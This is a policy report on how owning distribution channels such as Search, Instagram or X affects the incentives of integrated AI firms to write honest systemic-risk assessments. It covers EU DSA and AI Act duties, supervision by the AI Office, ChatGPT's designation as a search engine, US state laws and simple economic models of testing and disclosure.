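# Risk assessment incentives when one firm builds AI models and controls their distribution

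## What is an integrated AI firm, and what is a systemic-risk assessment?

Some companies that train AI models also own the products through which most people come across them. Google has Search and the Android phone system, Meta has Instagram and WhatsApp, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has owned both the AI developer xAI and the social network X since February 2026. European law requires firms of this size to assess the harm their services and models could do to society, and several have promised similar assessments in their own policies. The companies write these assessments themselves, about products they hope to launch soon. Does owning the distribution channel as well as the model make a company less honest in its assessments?

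Suppose a company runs a social network with half a billion users, has just trained a model that generates images from text, and could put a button for it under every post. Staff expect the button to keep people on the network longer and sell subscriptions, and a rival network may add one first. But the button would also let users make a degrading version of a stranger's photograph and post it where the stranger's friends will see it. SpaceX has faced roughly this choice with X and Grok, its family of models. Someone at the company has to assess in writing how likely this misuse is, how bad it would be, and whether the filters are good enough. Delaying the launch would lose the company some weeks of revenue, while much of the loss from wrongly judging the filters good enough would fall on strangers.

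If an unrelated developer had trained the model, the network would have had to buy it. As a separate company with its own lawyers and reputation, the network would have asked what the model does when people misuse it. Inside one firm, the people discussing that question are colleagues who share a chief executive.

### Degrees of integration

Economists call a firm vertically integrated when it owns successive stages in making and selling a product, such as an oil company that owns both wells and petrol stations. In AI, the stages run from chips and data centres, through data and models, to apps. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, identifies four stages where a large firm can disadvantage others: computing power, data, access to models, and product distribution. Distribution, which may be the least discussed of the four, here means control of the place where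 users encounter a model, such as a search engine, social network, operating system, browser or widely used app.

Corrigan is worried about competition rather than safety, but control of distribution matters for both. Whoever owns a channel can make one model the default, and most people don't change defaults. Google, for example, made its own model, Gemini, the default assistant on its Pixel phones. An integrated firm is a firm, or a group under common control, that both develops AI models and controls a mass channel through which those models reach users.

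Google is the clearest case of common ownership. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors in July that AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search, had passed a billion monthly users since its global expansion the previous October. More than 140 million people used Gemini to ask questions about YouTube videos in June. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that the separate Gemini app had also passed a billion monthly users by the end of October.

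Meta has both added AI to apps people already use and launched an AI product they must sign up for. Its AI assistant, available in apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram, already had more than a billion monthly users in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. In 2026 the company launched Muse, a personal AI agent that requires an account, and Muse Wonder, which Meta (2026) called its first frontier model, meaning one near the limit of current AI capabilities. About two months after Muse's August launch, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to Veiga (2026) in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. That is fast growth by ordinary standards, but the total is tiny compared with the 3.64 billion people who use at least one of Meta's apps on an average day. The comparison is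 rough, since Muse is newer and was counted in only two countries, but it gives some idea of how much an existing app can help an AI product reach users.

Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, acquired the holding company of X, formerly Twitter, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, treats both purchases as deals between entities under common control and restates the company's past accounts to include X and xAI. It also calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for SpaceX's AI business. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes at the time, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Another change may follow, since SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the third quarter, lists a possible combination with the carmaker Tesla among the matters under evaluation. Musk stayed in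 control of X through both acquisitions, so a definition of an integrated AI firm needs to cover groups of companies under common control as well as single companies.

A partnership ties firms together more loosely than integration does. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into Microsoft 365, its office software. Shishene Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into such deals, writes in *ProMarket* that the agency found the investment was in effect tied to OpenAI's promise to spend on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI at one point threatened antitrust action over the terms and has since signed a cloud deal with Amazon, neither of which a division of Microsoft would do. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) recounts that Apple took models from Google rather than pay to develop its own. In both arrangements, a second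 firm has to agree before a model reaches its users, and it can withdraw. This provides some check on a bad launch, but a weak one when both partners badly want the launch, and each can later blame the other.

OpenAI had no search engine or social network through which to distribute its models, so it built ChatGPT, which became a mass channel. OpenAI therefore counts as an integrated firm. Its position still differs from Meta's, because people open ChatGPT to use the model and can leave if they dislike it, whereas people open Instagram to see friends' photographs and come across the AI while scrolling. ChatGPT users do leave. Figures from the measurement company Comscore, cited by Rijo, put ChatGPT's share of US prompts across seven assistants at 70% in January 2026 and 50% in June, while Gemini's share rose from 17% to 30%.

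The least integrated developers sell mainly to other businesses, often through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Anthropic is the main example. In an analysis cited by Brookings, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, ahead of OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Meta and xAI, the firms with the biggest social networks, had very little of this market. Anthropic now also sells finished applications, such as the programming tool Claude Code, and so competes with companies that build on its models. A developer that starts by selling mainly to businesses can become more integrated within a few years.

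| Firm | Models | Main channels | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Gemini 4 | Search, Android, YouTube, Gemini app | Gemini app: over 1 billion monthly users, third quarter of 2026 | Rijo |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | Facebook, Messenger, Instagram, WhatsApp | 3.64 billion daily users across the four apps, third quarter of 2026 | Veiga |
| SpaceX | Grok | X, Grok app | X: about 550 million monthly users; Grok: 117 million, March 2026 | Social Media Today |
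| OpenAI | GPT series | ChatGPT | 50% of US prompts across seven assistants, June 2026 | Rijo |
| Anthropic | Claude | API, business tools | 40% of the enterprise market, end of 2025 | Brookings |

The figures aren't directly comparable. Meta counts people per day, while Google and SpaceX count them per month, and SpaceX counts only registered users. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic are market shares rather than numbers of users. The figures for X come from the trade site Social Media Today, which took them from SpaceX's listing documents and noted that they didn't match the 600 million monthly users X had been claiming for two years. The definitions may differ, but a company that has to answer to investors for a number has good reason to be careful with it, and the same applies to statements about risk.

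### From scope to publication

Systemic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or a market, though the EU's platform law and its AI law define it differently. A systemic-risk assessment is both the process by which a firm identifies and evaluates such risks and the document that results. The firm chooses the scope, gathers evidence, rates likelihood and severity, judges its safeguards, decides on release, and publishes the results in some form. In practice, these stages overlap and teams go back and forth between them.

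Choosing the scope is the first step of an assessment and gets the least attention. The company with the picture button could assess the model, the button, or the whole network with the button in it. Testing the model alone in a laboratory shows how many bad pictures it produces on request, but the harm on a network also depends on who reposts them and what the recommendation system does next. If the model team assesses the model and the network team assesses the network as it stood last year, both documents can be accurate while neither covers the combination. A manager who would rather not know about the risk can bring this about without lying, so a conflict of interest can most easily affect the assessment at this step.

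Integration makes it easier to gather evidence about risk. A developer that sells through an API sees the requests but usually can't track an image once the customer has it. A firm that owns both the model and the network can follow the image from the original request to any later complaint. SpaceX already keeps some of the necessary records, since it uses the source of server requests to distinguish people who use Grok's AI features from those who don't. The conflict lies in how the firm uses this advantage. The firm decides how many testers to hire, how long they get, and whether a trial in one small country is enough. A team with two weeks and a fixed launch date will find less than a team with three months.

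Some arithmetic shows what can happen at the rating stage. Let *N* be the number of pictures that users request in a day, *p* the share of requests that are abusive, *m* the share of those that the filters stop, and *s* the average harm from one that gets through. Expected daily harm is then

*H* = *N* × *p* × (1 − *m*) × *s*

Suppose an AI service receives ten million picture requests a day, one in a thousand is abusive, and filters stop 95% of the abusive ones. That leaves 500 abusive pictures a day. Staff who favor a slightly lower estimate might put abuse at one in two thousand, because the test users were perhaps unusually nasty, and assume the filters stop 97.5%, because an update is on its way. The estimate then drops to 125. If they also halve their estimate of the harm per picture, the expected harm is an eighth of what it was. A reasonable person could defend each of these adjustments.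 An assessment that uses words such as "low" and "moderate" instead of numbers leaves even more room for them.

The value of *m* is especially doubtful. Engineers test a filter against the misuse they have thought of, while users share tricks after launch and keep whatever works. The people who know a filter best are also often the people who built it, so they have a conflict of interest when they assess it. That conflict exists at every AI developer, whether or not it owns a social network, and breaking up the company would not remove it.

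A firm may consider profit when it decides whether to release a model, and it may openly accept a risk and give its reasons. The problem arises when it sets the launch date first and then makes the risk rating fit. Release is rarely a simple yes-or-no decision. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, its strongest model, on 28 October 2026, but at first gave it only to a group of trusted cyber defenders, according to Rijo. A firm that owns the distribution channel can also limit a feature to adults, or to one user in a hundred, and shut it off within the hour. Profit can also favour delay. Corrigan recalls that the telephone company AT&T invented the answering machine but held it back for fear of damaging its existing business.

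Publication is the last stage at which information can be lost from a risk assessment. Firms have legitimate reasons to leave some material out, since a detailed account of how testers beat a filter would help others do the same. They may also want to limit their legal exposure. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. A lawyer who reviews a draft risk assessment at a company facing liabilities of that size will want to soften some sentences, and outside readers of the final version can't tell whether a given cut protected the public or the company.

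### Three faults that look alike

Suppose the company publishes an assessment that rates the risk from the picture button as low, then launches the button. Within a week, thousands of abusive pictures of real people are circulating. Critics may be right to call the assessment dishonest, but at least three different sequences of events could have led to the same assessment and the same scandal.

The company may not have looked for the problem, for example if it never tested requests that included a photograph of a real person. It may have looked and withheld what it found, for example if testers got one such request in five past the filter but the published text mentions only "robust safeguards". Or it may have made an honest mistake, for example if testers tried hard for months and failed to get past the filter, and then a teenager found a phrasing that none of them had thought of.

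An assessment is honest if the firm examines the areas where harm is likely, reports what it knows, and would have reached a different conclusion had the facts been different. The last condition is needed because a firm can appear to meet the first two by choosing a test that the filter could hardly fail and reporting the result in full.

Outsiders need internal records to tell these histories apart, including the test plan and its date, the raw results, and any messages asking for more time. Even these records may not show why a firm failed to look. A team might skip a test because nobody thought of it or because a manager suspected what it would show, and the file would be empty either way. The remedies also differ. A regulator can require particular tests if a firm doesn't look for risks. Access to internal results, or protection for employees who speak up, can expose a firm that hides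 what it found. Neither approach does much for testers who made an honest mistake, because they need better methods, which separating them from the social network would not provide.

A series of assessments should be more informative than a single one, because honest mistakes should include both overestimates and underestimates of risk. But the public mainly sees the underestimates. When a firm overestimates a risk, it delays a product, no harm follows, and the press has nothing to report. Even a scrupulous firm's public record will therefore look like a series of underestimates. Comparing integrated firms with other developers only partly corrects for this, because a failure on a social network is much more visible than one in a customer's back-office software, which may never become public.

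## What must such a firm assess by law, and who checks it?

A company that adds its own image generator to its own social network comes under two EU laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the network, and the AI Act covers the model. When EU lawmakers wrote these laws, social networks and AI developers were mostly different companies, and much of the legal uncertainty today concerns firms that are both.

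### Duties on the network

The DSA's strictest duties apply to designated services, meaning platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has listed. At the end of August 2026, the list had 28 entries, including Facebook, Instagram, X and Google Search.

Article 34 requires the provider of such a service to assess the systemic risks from its design, functioning and use. This includes "related systems", such as the algorithms that choose what users see (FRA, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022). The provider must do this at least once a year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks, which this report calls an ad hoc assessment. A button that lets anyone alter a stranger's photograph would very probably require an ad hoc assessment, but the DSA sets no numerical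 test for "critical", and the firm makes the first judgement. If it decides that the feature is minor, there may be no document for anyone to inspect.

Article 35 then requires the firm to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. Its examples include redesigning the service, testing algorithms and labelling realistic fake images. Because the measures must fit the risks, a firm that rates a risk as low has to do less about it.

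Article 37 requires an independent auditor to check compliance at least once a year, at the firm's expense, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. As protections, the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the firm related services in the previous year. The standard the auditor applies is a bigger problem, because an audit can end up showing that a firm met a standard it wrote itself. When the European Commission (2023) issued its detailed audit rules, it removed any suggestion that auditors should replace management's criteria with their own, according to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*. Auditors can still comment on the benchmarks that management chose. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors' apparent reluctance to assess systemic risks in any depth.

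Under Article 41, the firm must also have an internal compliance function that is separate from its operations. Its officers must make sure that the firm identifies the risks and reports them properly. According to Prighter, the firm can't remove the head of this function without approval from its management body. That should protect the head from a product manager who is unhappy with their work, but not from an unhappy board. In an integrated firm, board members may want the model to succeed as much as they want the network to.

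The public may see a firm's risk assessment long after the Commission does. Under Article 42 of the Council of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the firm sends its assessment to the Commission when it is complete, but only has to publish it within three months of receiving the audit report. The first group of designated services came under these duties in late August 2023, and their assessments were published at the end of 2024. An AI developer may have replaced its main model several times in those fifteen months. The firm may also cut confidential information, and anything that could endanger security or harm users, from the published version. It has to give the Commission the complete version and its reasons for the cuts, so only the Commission can judge whether they are justified.

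The Commission can fine a firm up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission designated Temu in May 2024 and opened proceedings that October, so the fine came about two years after designation. A company worried about losing a few weeks to a rival may give little weight to a fine two years away when it sets a launch date.

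### Duties on the model

The AI Act distinguishes between a model, which a developer trains, and a system, which is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot. Its duties on systemic risk apply to the most capable general-purpose models, those that can do a wide range of tasks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission is reviewing that threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

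The definition of systemic risk, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, has three parts:

- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
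- It can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer through the companies that build on its model to their users.

Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use (RGPD, *Article 55*), report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 55 doesn't require a yearly audit, a protected compliance officer or publication of the assessment.

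Much of the practical detail is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and came out in July 2025. A company that signs it writes a framework explaining how it will judge risks and what level it will accept, then gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, a report on each model before release. Signatories have to look for a range of risks and always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers. The chapter calls for outside evaluators except in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

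Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Under *Article 55*, a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing doesn't create a presumption that the company complies, according to the official text of the 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex. It mainly gives the company and the AI Office an agreed way to discuss whether it does.

### What each law leaves out

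The DSA's list of risks covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public security, public health, gender-based violence, minors, and physical and mental well-being. Most of these harms come from what people see and do on a service, whereas the AI Act's definition of systemic risk is based on a model's capabilities.

| | DSA | AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | A designated platform or search engine | A highly capable general-purpose model |
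| Usual trigger | 45 million monthly EU users | More than 10^25 operations in training |
| Timing | Yearly, and before critical new features | No calendar in the article; before release under the code |
| Outside check | Yearly audit, paid for by the firm | None in the article; outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| Publication | After the audit, with cuts | None in the article; summaries under the code where needed |
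| Highest fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The picture button fits easily into the DSA's list, since it threatens dignity and private life and may produce illegal content. It fits the AI Act's definition of systemic risk less well, because that definition covers risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and small and old image models can also produce a degrading picture of a stranger. A developer would therefore have a respectable legal argument for leaving it out of its Article 55 assessment.

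Help with making a pathogen, by contrast, is central to the code, but a search engine or social network might give it only a paragraph under public security, or leave it out. The DSA also says little about a model before it becomes part of a service, so it largely misses the risks of the model being stolen or used inside the company.

Neither law clearly requires a firm to test the model and the recommendation system together. The DSA comes closest, because it requires the firm to consider related systems and how its service is used. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions reach, and a model has far more reach under every post on a large network than in a niche business tool. But the risk must also come from high-impact capabilities.

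The 2026 amendments partly close the gap for the picture button. They prohibit systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They also prohibit systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A firm's estimate of how well its filter blocks these images therefore affects whether it may offer the product. This gives the firm a strong reason to build a good filter, and perhaps a reason to be careful about recording the filter's failures.

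### The presumption for embedded models

Recital 118 of the AI Act, one of the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the Act's articles, covers models built into a designated service. The DSA's risk rules apply to such a model, and the corresponding AI Act duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks outside the DSA "emerge and are identified in such models" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 118*).

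The recital doesn't specify who has to identify those risks. The firm knows its model best, but it has little reason to search for a risk that would make it lose the presumption. Leerssen (2024), in *Embedded GenAI on Social Media*, thought the burden fell on the AI Office, which would have to show that there was a risk the DSA didn't cover.

Leerssen, a platform-law researcher at the University of Amsterdam, saw a possible double standard in the treatment of Imagine, a Meta feature that made images from the text of users' posts on Facebook and Instagram. Imagine worked much like Midjourney, an independent image generator, and Meta's own standalone AI service, yet it could come mainly under the DSA while they came under the AI Act. A small platform with a similar feature wouldn't get the presumption either, because only designated services do. Leerssen wrote that the largest services might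 therefore meet two risk management requirements by doing the work for one.

Google is now a larger example. AI Mode is part of Google Search, a designated service, so the presumption could apply to the model behind it. The Gemini app isn't one of the three search engines on the Commission's list. People can ask the same question in either product, but the law may handle the risk assessment differently for each.

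The presumption may carry limited weight because it appears only in a recital of the AI Act, not in any article. Recitals "do not bind on their own", as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* puts it, though courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that nobody can rely on a recital to escape one of the law's provisions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also treats the duties on models as continuing when a company builds a model into a system.

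Recital 118 also applies only "to the extent that" a model is embedded. A developer that also sells the model through an API or offers it in a separate app, as happens with most of the best-known models, would still need to assess those uses. A small image generator below the computing threshold may have no Article 55 duties for the presumption to cover. The presumption should therefore matter most for a very capable model that a firm offers only within its own platform. There may be few such firms today, but they are the most integrated ones.

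Leerssen raised a separate question about liability. EU law generally protects a platform from liability for users' illegal posts until it knows about them, but this protection covers information that users provide, which may not include an image from the platform's own model. Leerssen thought the protection could still apply in many cases because the user decides whether to post the image. If courts disagreed, an integrated firm would face more legal risk from an illegal image than a network that only hosts it.

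### One supervisor since August 2026

The AI Act made the Commission the only supervisor of general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) amended the Act to give the AI Office, rather than national authorities, sole power to enforce it for many systems built on those models. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the new supervisory powers have applied since 2 August.

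Amended Article 75(1), which the European Commission's *Article 75* gives in full, makes the AI Office responsible for two main kinds of system. The first is a system built on a general-purpose model, if the same company, or companies in the same undertaking, developed both. An undertaking can be a group of companies under common control, so the rule still applies if a group keeps its model developer and its app maker in separate subsidiaries. The second is a system that is itself a designated service or part of one, whoever made the model.

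The first branch has exceptions. National authorities still supervise systems related to products covered by certain EU product-safety laws, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office supervises a company that uses a system only if that company is also the system's provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. For example, a bank that uses an unrelated developer's chatbot stays under national supervision.

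Integration thus changes who checks the firm. A social network and the AI developer that owns it now face one European authority, whereas two unrelated companies might have faced the AI Office for the model and a national regulator for the product. A single supervisor can examine the whole chain, and the firm has less room to exploit differences between regulators. That supervisor is also a single point of failure, though a national authority with good grounds for suspicion can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

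The change affects supervision more than substantive duties. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties still apply to models, and the Omnibus didn't create a systemic-risk assessment for systems. Recital 31 bases the wider powers on the need for coherence and the reach of these systems. Under recital 32, when a system is a designated service or part of one, the DSA's assessment, mitigation and audit duties are the "first point of entry" for assessing it, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Like recital 118, recital 32 puts the DSA first, but it contains no presumption that the firm has complied.

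Under recital 32, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other "only provided the undertaking agrees". New Article 75a, which is binding, unlike the recital, likewise limits the use of information collected under it to the purposes of the AI Act. Suppose the AI Office learns from internal tests that the picture filter fails one time in five. The officials checking the network's DSA assessment apparently couldn't use those results in a case against it without the company's consent. They could request the same tests under their own powers, but they would need to know what to ask for. The rule protects companies against open-ended searches, but it also partly preserves the split between model and network that a firm can exploit when it chooses the scope of an assessment.

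The powers themselves are considerable. Under the amended Act, the AI Office can:

- order a company to give access to its AI systems and explain them;
- order it to keep documents;
- inspect its premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff;
- appoint outside experts and auditors to help;
- make a company's promises binding, and reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information;
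- impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

The AI Office can also fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. A company may decline a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct. For AI systems, the maximum fine for a misleading answer is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with 3% for most other breaches. If an honest answer would certainly reveal a breach and lead to the full 3% fine, a misleading answer with an even chance of being caught would cost, on average, half of the combined 4%, or 2%. On these numbers, lying would be cheaper unless the chance of discovery was above three in four. This calculation leaves out reputation, lawsuits and an order to withdraw the product, any of which could reverse the result.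 But it suggests that inspections and interviews with staff, which raise the chance of discovery, may do more to encourage honesty than the fine for misleading answers. For AI models, the Act sets the same 3% ceiling for misleading information as for other breaches, which is a better deterrent.

The fine also applies to a firm's replies to officials, not directly to what the firm writes in its own assessment, so an official has to ask the right question before the fine can apply.

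### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that until then contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI's own count of average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, which it had declared as 159.1 million, has since risen to 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September, according to its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

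The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* sets the start of the new duties at four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Press reports gave different dates: MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, and PPC Land gave the end of December. OpenAI's first DSA assessment is therefore due within weeks. If publication takes as long as it did for the first group of services, the public will see the assessment in about April 2028.

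It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. In its press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it converses with users and can also search the web, and claimed powers to investigate "where applicable, any related system". OpenAI used narrower wording in its response, saying that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA", as quoted in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*.

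Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that most people don't experience ChatGPT mainly as a search engine. The Commission's decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a related system under Article 34. In *Between Search and Platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) go further and would classify ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform, partly because it stores users' inputs and the custom versions of ChatGPT they create.

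The difference matters for some of the most serious harms. If a lonely teenager talks to ChatGPT every night and becomes increasingly distressed, but the model never searches the web, the narrow reading might leave this out of OpenAI's assessment, even though minors and mental well-being are both on the DSA's list. The broad reading seems better, because the DSA refers to related systems and because search is hard to separate from chat when the model moves between them. OpenAI decides the scope itself until the Commission or a court settles the question.

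### California and New York

The two main American state laws on frontier models don't cover distribution. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, protects employees who report them, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and lawmakers amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, is due to take effect on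 1 January 2027. It adds an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents. The spread of thousands of abusive pictures on a social network wouldn't normally count as a catastrophic risk under either law.

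## Does controlling distribution make honest assessment more or less rewarding?

European and American law let a firm decide, at least at first, how hard to look for a danger. A firm is more likely to look if finding the danger would save it money. Owning the distribution channel changes this incentive in several ways, some of which favour honesty.

### One launch in numbers

The illustrative model below uses made-up numbers, and its letters are separate from those in the earlier estimate of daily harm. Suppose a firm has the picture button ready, and launching it is worth *V* million euros to the firm. The button has a probability *p* of being dangerous, in which case launching it unchanged would cause harm *H*. The firm expects to bear only a share *s* of that harm, through liability, fines or lost trust. This amount, *sH*, is its private exposure, and other people bear the rest.

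The firm can first run a test that costs *c* and always reveals a danger if there is one. If it finds one, the firm delays the launch while engineers fix the button. The delay costs the firm a fraction *L* of *V*, and the fix prevents the harm.

A firm that launches without testing expects to make *V* − *psH*. A firm that tests and acts on the result expects *V* − *pLV* − *c*. Testing therefore pays only if

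*p*(*sH* − *LV*) > *c*

which is the same as

*s* > (*LV* + *c*/*p*) / *H*

So testing is worthwhile for a firm only if its private exposure exceeds the sum of two costs: the cost of delay, and the cost of the test divided by the chance of danger. The division is needed because most tests find nothing. In the table, the chance of danger is one in ten, delay costs 20% of the launch's value, and the test costs 1. The table compares a separate developer with an integrated firm that earns three times as much from the launch because it also owns the network.

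| | Separate developer | Integrated firm, same harm | Integrated firm, triple harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of launch, *V* | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Harm if dangerous, *H* | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Cost of delay, *LV* | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Private exposure needed before testing pays | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| The same, as a share of the harm | 7.5% | 17.5% | 5.8% |
| Expected profit without a test, if *s* = 10% | 96 | 296 | 288 |
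| Expected profit with a test, if *s* = 10% | 97 | 293 | 293 |

If each firm expects to pay a tenth of the harm, the separate developer tests. The integrated firm skips the test if the harm stays at 400 but runs it if the harm triples. Its decision depends on whether its private exposure grows with its private gain. In this example the gain triples, and exposure has to grow by a factor of about 2.3 to keep testing worthwhile. Exposure doesn't have to triple because the test costs the same in a large firm as in a small one.

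A firm that paid for all the harm would test in every column and gain at least 33 by doing so. The integrated firm in the middle column skips a test that is well worth running, and does so without anyone lying or breaking a disclosure rule.

Which column is realistic probably depends on the type of harm. A degrading picture does more damage on a large network, where the victim's friends will see it, so distribution increases the harm along with the profit. If a model can help a skilled attacker make a pathogen, distribution may hardly change the harm, because the attacker would seek the model out wherever it was sold. But a billion ordinary users would still make the launch more valuable. On this reasoning, owning a channel most weakens the incentive to test for the catastrophic risks that the AI Act's code and California's law emphasise.

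Even when the harm grows with reach, the firm may bear a smaller share of it. People whose pictures are altered by users may not be customers, and customers who object may stay because their friends are on the network. Among legal penalties, the EU's maximum fines grow with the company's turnover, but California's limit per violation stays the same however many people the model reaches.

Size can also make a firm more careful. A large group has an established product to protect and advertisers who may leave. A small developer can't pay out more than it owns. If the separate developer had assets of 20, its exposure could never reach the 30 at which testing becomes worthwhile, however strict the liability law was. A victim would then recover more by suing a large firm such as Meta or Google.

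Managers' optimism may affect whether a model gets tested as much as who owns distribution does. If managers at the separate developer put the chance of danger at one in a hundred rather than one in ten, they would run the test only if they expected to pay for at least 30% of the harm. For the integrated firm in the middle column, the threshold is 40%. Staff who have worked on a model for a year and seen few problems could sincerely believe the lower probability.

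### After a bad result

Once the test has come back bad, its cost no longer affects the decision. The firm can report the result and accept the delay, which costs *LV*. It can also bury the result and launch, which costs its private exposure plus whatever penalty it expects for concealment. Let *F* be that expected penalty, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The firm tells the truth only if

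*sH* + *F* > *LV*

If it bears 10% of the harm, the separate developer stands to lose 40 by withholding the result and 20 from the delay if it reports, so it reports even without a penalty. The integrated firm in the middle column also stands to lose 40 by withholding the result, but the delay would cost it 60. It reports only if the expected penalty for withholding exceeds 20, which requires a fine above 80 if the chance of getting caught is one in four.

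But in this model, a firm that would hide a bad result has no reason to pay for the test. The firm is tempted to hide a bad result when it has another reason to test, such as a legal requirement or the chance of also finding ordinary bugs.

Suppose the test is worth 2 to the integrated firm as a way of finding bugs. Without a penalty for concealment, the firm expects 297 if it tests and conceals any bad result, and 296 if it doesn't test, so it runs the test. Then a regulator introduces an expected penalty of 30 for concealment. Concealing a bad result would now cost 70 and reporting it would cost 60, so the firm would report it. But testing and reporting brings in only 295 on average, less than the 296 from not testing, so the firm cancels the test. It has concealed nothing, but the button is as dangerous as before and the engineers don't find the bugs.

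Higher liability for the harm itself affects both decisions. If the firm expects to pay 20% of the harm and faces no penalty for concealment, it earns 292 by launching without a test and 295 by testing and reporting. A penalty for failing to test would also work, such as the Commission's fine on Temu for failing to assess risks.

The DSA and the AI Act both require some assessment, so a large firm that would rather not know the results is more likely to weaken its test than to skip it. In the model, a firm either tests or doesn't, but the same incentive applies to how thorough the test is.

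### When silence gives a firm away

Economists have an argument for expecting firms to publish bad news even when there is no penalty for withholding it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a monopolist whose customers will never return, and who therefore has the most to gain from misleading them. Suppose it sells closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples, and it knows how many are in each. If it promises at least six apples, buyers can infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Buyers will assume that a box with no label is empty. Grossman proved that this seller does best by disclosing everything. This process is called unraveling, because the sellers with the best products disclose first, and buyers then think less of those who stay silent.

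The proof assumes that buyers know the seller has counted the apples and can check the statement afterwards at no cost, which rules out lying. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesperson who holds several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but can't falsify them. The result requires a buyer who can tell when something is missing. Such a buyer assumes the worst about whatever is withheld, so the salesperson discloses everything. Milgrom suggested that the same kind of model could apply to a regulated firm trying to persuade a regulator.

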